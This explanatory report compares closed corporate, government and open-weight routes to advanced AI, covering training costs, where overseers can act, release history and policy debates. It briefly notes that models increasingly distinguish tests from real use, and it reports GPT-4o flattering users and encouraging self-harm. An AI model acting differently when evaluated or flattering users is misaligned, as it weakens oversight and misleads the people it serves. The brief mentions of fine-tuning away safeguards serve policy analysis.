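# Closed corporate, government and open-source routes to advanced AI

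## Three routes to an advanced model and what overseers can act on

Advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents, reach their users by three routes. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models, keep them on servers they control and sell access. Governments train, adapt or run models for themselves, partly in secret. Other developers, including companies, universities and public institutes, publish their models for anyone to download. Models are made in much the same way on every route, and each is a very large file of numbers. The routes differ in who controls that file, and therefore in who can test the model, watch how people use it, correct it or withdraw it.

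Those numbers are the model's weights. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model, even without the developer's consent.

### How a model is made

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, code and images from the internet, to give it a broad base of information. For leading models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then makes the raw model useful. Staff write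 or grade sample answers, and the developer rewards the model for answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a computer can check. This stage needs less computing power ("compute") but a lot of human labour. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then build the surrounding product, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. After release, they monitor and update it.

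Frontier companies disclose little about their training runs, so the clearest accounts come from smaller projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole run at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The larger model has 32 billion weights. Its main pretraining phase covered about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and took nine and a half days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, then 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering material and one on long documents. Post-training added about nine days, largely because the team had little theory to guide its choice of settings and had to repeat each step with different ones. The whole run lasted about 56 days, and at $2 per chip-hour the cluster would have cost $2.75 million.

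Pretraining dominates both such budgets and electricity use. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pretraining took roughly 235,000 of its model's 250,000 chip-hours, that post-training took about 4,000, and that the total cost was about €500,000. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 billion weights on Alps, a public supercomputer in Switzerland. They put the main run at around 6 million chip-hours and 5 gigawatt-hours, and estimated that 4,096 chips could repeat it in about 90 days.

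A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates from disclosed power capacity that OpenAI's data centres have the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, used for both training and serving customers. It reports that OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Staff are still a large expense. For an older group of models that included GPT-3 and GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that researchers' pay made up 29–49% of development cost and energy only 2–6%.

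The final training run of a released model accounts for a small part of research compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest paid for trial runs, machine-written training data and models that were never released. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns this from the leaders should be able to avoid much of that expense. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and estimates for three companies with wide error margins can't settle the question. It is clearer that a rule covering only the final run of a released model misses most of the work.

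### Changing a model and copying what it can do

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, to change its skills or behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and further fine-tuning can undo this. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that harmless data sometimes weaken it by accident. Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining is a more durable defence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Anyone who holds the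 weights can fine-tune freely. Customers of a closed model can do so only if the company offers it as a service, on the company's machines. Larger changes require some further pretraining, which still uses less energy than starting over. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the logged runs of this kind used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with 5 for the original.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Because this doesn't require the teacher's weights, a company that guards its weights perfectly can still lose part of its lead when others train on the outputs of the service it sells. Researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, although those students had already been pretrained. Distillation alone cannot make a student better than the best existing teacher.

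### Three questions that separate the routes

Who pays for the model and decides what happens to it? Who holds the weights? Who is allowed to know about it?

On the closed corporate route, the company pays and decides. Outsiders know what the company tells them or what the law requires it to disclose, and they know least about internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model before or without releasing it. On the government route, a state body pays and decides, at least about its own use. The weights are stored on machines under the state's authority, perhaps on a network with no link to the public internet, and knowledge of the model may be limited to people with a security clearance. On the open-weight route, the developer pays and decides to publish the weights, which it cannot undo. Anyone can then hold and study them, but nobody has a list of the users.

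These answers can occur in any combination. Apertus was trained on a public supercomputer, but anyone can download its weights, so public money alone does not put a model on the government route. The same weights can also be used on all three routes. For example, a company might train a model and sell access to it through a website. A defence ministry could then buy a licence, copy the weights to an isolated network and fine-tune them on secret documents. A year later, the company, which now has a better model, could publish the original weights. A customer, an intelligence analyst and a student with rented chips would then all be using nearly the same weights. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw, the company could switch off its own service within the hour, but it could not disable the student's copy and might not know what the ministry had done with its copy. Attackers can use an open-weight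 model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, so publication would also help the ministry's adversaries study its secret model.

A developer can publish a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. Weights may also be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of this up to December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

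### Open-weight and open-source models

Most downloadable models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training code and data. Press reports often call any downloadable model "open source". Meta, for example, released its Llama models with code for running them but not for training them, and under a restrictive licence. Open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, according to one estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

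The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets stricter requirements in its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. A developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a close equivalent. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the result for any purpose. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must describe where they came from and how it selected and processed them.

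Disclosing more than the weights helps people who want to understand a model. Ettinger and colleagues published their data, code and intermediate versions of their model, so a researcher can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the material it learned from. With only the weights, it is hard to rule out that a model scored well on a test because its training data included the questions. The extra disclosure makes little difference to control over later use, since the developer has released the weights in both cases.

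### Where an overseer can act

An overseer may be a regulator, a government testing body, a legislative committee or an auditor hired by the developer. It can act at seven points: the training run, the stored weights, user access, testing before release, incident reports, inspection and recall.

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they work and the operations each completes in an hour, so overseers can base a rule on that figure. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put their run at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. The same rule is much less effective for later changes, which can require far less computation. All the post-training in *EngGPT2* took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 19,000 times fewer, and someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model may use fewer still. Once training ends, an overseer can require the developer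 to guard the stored weights and record every copy, but this works only as long as there is a custodian to hold responsible.

A closed model offers the most control at the point of access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the company's usual tools: checking who its customers are, filtering requests and answers, looking for misuse and enforcing its terms. Developers layer such tools on top of safety training so that one failure does not defeat the rest, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Publishing the weights removes the outer layers. The developer can ship a filter with the weights, but the user can switch it off. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a dangerous variant, which stops casual users but not people who saved a copy. All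 the controls can exist on an isolated government network, but the agency operates them, and the company that supplied the model learns only what the agency passes on.

Testing before release is possible on every route, but the tests need to differ. For a closed model, testers can examine the product as customers will use it, filters included. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues argue, testers should measure the worst that a well-resourced team could extract by fine-tuning, and should set a lower limit on dangerous abilities than for a closed model. Z.ai helped write their framework, even though it publishes open-weight models itself. Release is also a poor trigger for testing, because a company may use a model internally for months beforehand and a secret government model may never be released. For these models, first use matters more than release. On every route, tests are also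 weakened because models increasingly distinguish them from real use.

An incident can be reported only if someone notices it. A company or government agency can search its own logs for incidents, but the developer of a published model learns of harm only from outsiders who notice it and can identify the model involved.

Open models are the easiest to inspect. Researchers can examine the internal workings of a published model without permission, while a closed company's customers see only its model's answers. Inspecting a secret government model requires people with clearance, and the usefulness of their inspection depends on what they are allowed to examine and whom they may tell. Flaws are easier to fix in a closed model, because its developer can correct it for every user at once, whereas an open-weight developer can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it.

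Closed and open-weight models differ most sharply in whether their developer can recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can delay this loss of control by releasing a model in stages, first to vetted testers, then through its own servers, and finally as downloadable weights. It keeps the same control as the developer of a closed model until it releases the weights.

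| Point of action | Closed company model | Government route | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Yes | Yes, for overseers with clearance if the run is secret | Yes for the original run; hardly for later fine-tuning by others |
| Stored weights | Yes, with the company as custodian | Yes, with the agency as custodian | Only before publication |
| Users' access | Yes: customer checks, filters, logs, suspension | Yes, but the agency runs the controls | Only at hosting sites and rented servers |
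| Testing before release | Yes, ideally before internal use | Yes, before first use | Yes, and it must cover altered versions |
| Incident reports | Yes, from the company's own logs | Yes, perhaps only through secret channels | Partly, from whoever notices and reports |
| Inspection | With the company's consent or under legal compulsion | By people with clearance | Of the weights, by anyone; of data and code, only if published |
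| Recall | Yes | Yes, by the agency; not necessarily by the supplier | No |

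## 2019 to 2024: companies withdraw their models and others publish theirs

The closed and open-weight routes grew out of a common practice of publishing new language models. Many AI researchers came from universities or open-source software, where people shared their work on principle. OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded as a non-profit in late 2015, broke with the practice of publishing in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it.

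### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more, and about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

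OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped to limit how many did so at first, so that the field had time to discuss what it should publish. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million weights and gave the two larger versions to selected partners in AI and security research. It judged that the new version was riskier than the smallest, but that many groups could already train something similar. In this approach, called staged release, a developer publishes a family of models gradually, smallest first, and looks for harm after each step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on release methods, lists four sizes of GPT-2 released over nine months.

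OpenAI released the full model in November. It had seen no significant misuse at the earlier stages, and OpenAI (2024) recalled that this gave it the confidence to publish everything. The lack of observed misuse was weak evidence, because OpenAI could not see how people used the copies they had downloaded, and the largest model was the most likely to attract misuse.

### Why it paid to keep models closed

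OpenAI lost no sales by holding back GPT-2, because it had no product yet, but it already badly needed money. The founders had first planned to raise $100 million. By early 2017, according to a later OpenAI account, they had worked out that they would need billions of dollars a year, largely for compute. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

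In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a for-profit company that capped its investors' returns. It explained that it would have to spend billions on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, but OpenAI expected to need much more. At a conference, Altman predicted that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019).

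GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and sold access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: sales would help pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model anyway, and a company that controls access can respond to misuse. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live and promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

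The argument from size is the weakest of these. It explains why OpenAI offered a service, but the company could also have published the weights. Some later evidence supports the argument from control. In its 2024 account, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to find and shut out state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI noticing.

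Revenue was the most far-reaching reason for keeping models closed, because customers' payments buy compute, which helps produce a more capable model, which brings in more customers. A developer that publishes its weights immediately weakens this cycle, since any cloud company can then sell the same model for less because it didn't pay to train it. Keeping data and training methods secret also protects the developer's next model, by making rivals repeat the trial runs that Denain and Wu found use most research compute. Closed developers can also improve their models using customers' feedback and usage records, which developers that publish weights mostly lack.

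By 2023 several leading laboratories had stopped publishing their strongest models. DeepMind kept Chinchilla entirely private, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to GPT-4 and Claude 2. The laboratories cited both competition and misuse, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered, because either is a reason to withhold a model. GPT-2 is the best evidence that the safety concern was sincere, because OpenAI had nothing to sell when it first withheld the model, and it published the model within the year. OpenAI's later flagship models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, were products, so it also had a commercial reason to keep them closed.

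### EleutherAI rebuilds GPT-3 in public

A month after the API opened, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*. Anyone could join, and almost all the discussion was public. The group assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and then published GPT-Neo in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, GPT-J with 6 billion, and in early 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B with 20 billion.

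The last of these was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. It did better than a 13-billion-weight model from Meta's researchers on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four. The volunteers depended on donated computing power, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied the chips for the largest model. The volunteers couldn't afford to search for the best training settings at full scale, or even to pay OpenAI for a full set of tests on GPT-3. Phang and colleagues also describe members who lost interest halfway through a project or delivered late. Open collaboration could reproduce the method in OpenAI's papers, but success brought it no extra income.

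EleutherAI defended publication on safety grounds, arguing that researchers need access to large models to study their dangers. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on the group's largest model, points to several studies of language models' limits that earlier releases had made possible. It also accuses the advocates of secrecy of inconsistency, since they kept using large models themselves and objected only to other people having them. It argues that companies and governments rich enough to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual.

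That may be true of any one individual, but anyone who wants a published model can get it, including organised criminals and governments that could not have trained it. Access was also unequal, because running GPT-NeoX-20B economically took two high-end gaming graphics cards or one professional card, and fine-tuning took much more.

Larger organisations soon began sharing models too. In May 2022, Meta gave researchers OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3. Some EleutherAI members contributed to BLOOM, a model trained on a French public supercomputer.

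### LLaMA and the business of giving models away

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights. As a middle course, it let only approved researchers download the weights. Within days somebody posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator, and by March anyone could get a copy. The year before, Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but those weights also leaked, 12 days after the service opened.

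Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley demanded an explanation from Mark Zuckerberg in a letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They argued that Meta should have foreseen LLaMA's spread and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks. They reported that ChatGPT refused a request for a letter in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators granted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field, but asked why Meta hadn't let researchers use the model on its own servers. That would have kept the file in one place, whereas anyone Meta approved to download it could pass it on.

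In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for commercial as well as research use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. One likely motive was commercial. The senators mentioned in their letter that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it gave up few sales by publishing, and outside developers who improved Llama did unpaid work on technology that Meta used in its own products. Training the Llama 2 series took 3.3 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices, an amount that a company of Meta's size could afford to give away.

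Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in 2023, had no advertising business to support it. It released an early model, Mixtral 8x7B, directly through BitTorrent. Free models quickly made the company known to developers, and it could then charge for access to stronger models that it kept closed, such as Mistral Large in February 2024. In a comment to the US government that year, OpenAI listed similar motives across the industry: brand, recruiting, and a community of developers who build on a company's technology.

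In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. In an open letter with the release, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as its apps had depended on Apple's phones. These were sound reasons for Meta to publish in 2024, but they also meant that the supply of the best Western open-weight models depended on the strategy of a few companies. Any of them could decide not to publish its next model, although it couldn't recall the weights it had already published.

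OpenAI, by contrast, moved toward publishing its models. Early in 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, Altman conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing (Fortune, 2025). An executive at the data company Databricks told Fortune that an open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who can't use ChatGPT, such as a financial company that must keep its data on its own machines. OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b later that year.

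### The case for caution

As LLaMA spread, whether to publish models went from a question of research etiquette to a policy dispute. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early case for restraint in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks.) They accepted that open-sourcing had so far done much more good than harm, and that existing models were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They were concerned about models they expected soon, which might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

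Openness tends to favour defenders in ordinary software, because many people read the code, someone finds the flaw and users install the fix. Seger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect the reverse with highly capable models. Attackers can study a published model and find weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. Flaws in a model are slow and expensive to investigate, and often have no known simple fix. When the developer releases a better version, malicious users have good reason to keep the old one. Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's safeguards.

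They did not want a general ban. They recommended that developers test what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning. They also recommended looking for other ways to provide the benefits of openness, such as deeper access for researchers and auditors, staged release and public involvement in decisions about AI. They said governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough, for example through licensing or liability. They thought some models would be too dangerous to publish at first but might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences.

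The developer grants these substitutes, so an auditor with special access depends on the company's goodwill unless a law guarantees that access. Closed companies also retire old models, and researchers can then no longer repeat experiments on them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that some research needs a model without safety filters, such as simulations of how people behave online, including their toxic remarks. They also cite a 2023 index in which the major open developers were generally more transparent than closed ones. But they caution that weights alone don't reveal where a model's biases come from, and that publishing them does little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that make the chips.

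### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues objected mainly to how people argued about the dangers. A critic would show that an open model could give accurate information about a deadly virus, and would treat this as proof of risk, although the same information was on the internet. They proposed to measure marginal risk instead, meaning the risk that a published model adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. Their test has six steps. Here it is for one threat, automated searching for security flaws in software, with the answers they gave in February 2024:

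1. Identify the threat and who poses it. Attackers use a tool to search programs for flaws that let them break in. They may be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. It was already substantial. Attackers had long used fuzzers, which feed a program streams of unusual input until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
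3. Establish the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run the same search tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report problems.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They doubted that closed models were much safer here, because honest security staff make the same requests as attackers and a company would struggle to tell them apart.
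5. Ask how easily society could defend against any added risk. Defenders could use language models too. Researchers had already used them to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google used them to explain what suspicious files do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.

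They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people. People were already fine-tuning open image models to depict particular people, a non-expert could use the result on a laptop or phone, and victims had suffered documented harm. The test therefore didn't always favour openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six had left out part of the analysis. Those studies might have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

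The low rating for flaw-searching is out of date. It depended on the lack of known cases in step 4 and on the steady balance assumed in step 6, and neither holds any longer. By 2026 AI systems were finding software flaws in large numbers, for attackers as well as defenders. The argument that the models help defenders has held up better. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of open-weight models is that defenders can run them on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks. Their analysis would also change the answer to step 1, because the largest open-weight models now need so much compute that, in their view, well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk from them.

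Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave would-be attackers little more information about biological weapons than the internet did. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could no longer rule out through testing that the models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

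The test also has gaps, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, and it covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Once a model is public, it also becomes part of the existing technology that the next model is compared with, so many releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot, without any one of them looking dangerous.

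The two sides disagreed more about what to do while evidence was missing than about the facts of 2023 and 2024. Kapoor and colleagues wanted better research before anyone restricted a technology with known benefits. Seger and colleagues favored waiting, because a developer that waits can still publish later. Waiting also prevents some research and competition, but that loss is easier to reverse.

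### Washington monitors and California's governor vetoes

In October 2023, US President Biden signed an executive order that asked the Commerce Department for advice on powerful models with public weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the work and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July, compares three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

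NTIA recommended monitoring. It adopted the idea of marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Restrictions would slow safety research, might drive talent abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing models. They could also miss existing harms, since people were making sexual images of children with open models far smaller than those the order covered. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech.

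NTIA (2024) wanted the government to monitor actively. It should support research and, where appropriate, require audits, including audits of closed models. It should also define measurable signs of danger and the levels at which it would reconsider its policy. If a model crossed those levels, the responses could include limits on access or, as the agency suggested in its summary, controls on the physical materials needed for a biological weapon. Closed models could serve as an early warning, because open models will probably have the same abilities later, so NTIA wanted the government to track the lag between the two.

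The agency acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after somebody had released the dangerous model. That would be too late for an open-weight model. The early warning is also only as long as the lag, which Epoch AI estimates was about four months by early 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in 2026 the federal government went beyond monitoring and began to intervene in companies' releases over their models' cyber capabilities.

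In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and would have made developers liable in some circumstances (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). It would have required developers to have safeguards and safety policies, created a state board to oversee them, and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down. The legislators accepted that nobody can switch off a published model, and the requirement covered only models that developers directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

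Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected chiefly to its threshold. Regulating only the largest and most expensive models, Newsom (2024) wrote, could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards even to trivial uses of a large system, without considering whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

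The abusive images that NTIA described support his point about small models, but the bill did not address that kind of harm. For catastrophic harms, size was a reasonable guide in 2024. OpenAI, which opposed the bill, had told NTIA in March that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars should test for catastrophic risks, and that cheaper models were much less likely to pose them. A more obvious gap in the threshold was that it would not have covered the most powerful open-weight model of the time, the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta had trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

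Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

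## 2022 to 2026: models built by governments and proposals for a state AGI project

Some governments have funded their own AI models as well as regulating companies. The publicly known ones are research models, and none is at the frontier. A separate debate, mostly American, is about whether a state should take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

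### BLOOM and Apertus

France provided the computing power for the first large publicly funded model. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released the model, BLOOM, in July 2022. It has 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3. The researchers trained it for about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, using a grant of computing time worth roughly €3 million. The training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The French state left the decisions to the researchers, who published the weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses.

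GPT-3 was already two years old by then, and OpenAI released GPT-4 eight months later. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which was also well behind the leading models. Training it took about 17 times as many operations as training BLOOM, but less than a fifth as many as training the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta had released the year before.

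The Swiss team was more ambitious about openness and legal compliance. It published its training code and the means to rebuild its training data, and it excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before they opted out. Few companies accept such limits. With Apertus, a small country produced a competent model that outsiders can inspect from end to end, but keeping up with the frontier this way would require a much larger budget every year.

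### The Genesis Mission

The United States has a much larger programme. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump's executive order of 24 November, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the Department of Energy in charge because the department runs 17 national laboratories, with some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of scientific data.

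The order calls for a shared platform on which researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments. Despite the comparison, it does not direct anyone to build AGI. The department has since begun to write "Super Intelligence" where the order had "AI", but the projects are in fields such as nuclear energy, materials and the electricity grid. The official goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

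A researcher signs in to the platform through their institution, chooses a model and connects it to the laboratories' data and simulation software. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory show how several agents could then divide the work. One proposes a hypothesis, others set up a simulation and analyse the results, and another designs an experiment for an automated laboratory to run. The language models behind these agents can run on a laboratory's own machines or in a company's cloud. According to the slides, the models team combines "frontier industry capability" with the department's expertise, so the platform depends on companies for its strongest general models.

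By July 2026 the programme's consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to Burt (2026) in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. In October, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Credits and tools cost a company less to provide than their list price suggests, and they get researchers used to its products. In return, members benefit from the department's data, expertise and facilities. IFP, a Washington think tank, warns in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* against deals that simply hand public money, data or knowledge to industry.

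Genesis rents closed models, but it also uses open-weight ones and plans to publish some itself. Reflection AI, a US company that wants to build the most advanced American open-weight models, is to supply models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced its own series of open-weight models. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the company Arcee, and has invited universities, laboratories and companies to contribute scientific text, test problems and expert reviewers.

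#### Budget lines and chips

The order provided no money because an executive order cannot create funding, as the Institute for Law and AI points out. The department had to start with the money it already had. It labelled $320 million of awards as Genesis funding in December 2025 and offered another $293 million to research teams in March. IFP found that most of this money came from the department's ordinary research budget. A 2025 tax and spending law supplied $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

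Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues that the department took money from existing programmes, renamed it and made the same offices compete to get it back. The budget lines in the December package, which covered the first awards, support his account at least in part, because they include $79 million for a long-standing scientific computing programme and $16 million for an existing fusion experiment. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. It's less clear how much of the later money is new. At a summit in July the White House science adviser announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, and in October the department awarded $159 million for larger projects, as Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission,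 quantum computing initiatives*.

For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy. The money would support seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By the summer, the House had signalled that it would not provide the extra money, and the Senate was still deliberating.

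Even the full request is small by industry standards. At the rate OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, $1.2 billion would last about nine days. The $5 billion in federal commitments, which may cover several years, would last about five weeks.

The difference in chips is just as large. Lux, the first Genesis supercomputer, has about 10,000 AMD chips, and Lockwood gives a similar number of Nvidia chips for Equinox, planned for Argonne. Each of these chips is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, according to their makers' figures for peak speed. Together the two machines would equal about 50,000 H100s, or 3% of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million. A third machine, Solstice, for which Nvidia has announced 100,000 chips, would raise the total to about a sixth of OpenAI's.

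Lux came online within a year and ranked 14th on the November 2026 list of the world's fastest supercomputers (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). If the department gave all of Lux to one training run for three months, and the chips worked at 40% of their peak speed, it could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The government could therefore carry out a single large run. But it would need many trial runs first, and hundreds of scientific projects compete for time on the department's machines. It would also need staff who know how to train such a model, most of whom work for the companies.

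#### What the programme delivered by its deadlines

The order gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one scientific challenge. The department showed the platform on 22 July at its summit in Washington. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Laboratory staff were proudest of the shared sign-in, which had been both a technical and an administrative problem. The department also promised 278 newly funded teams access to the platform. The video is evidence that a prototype existed, but not that researchers were already using the platform routinely.

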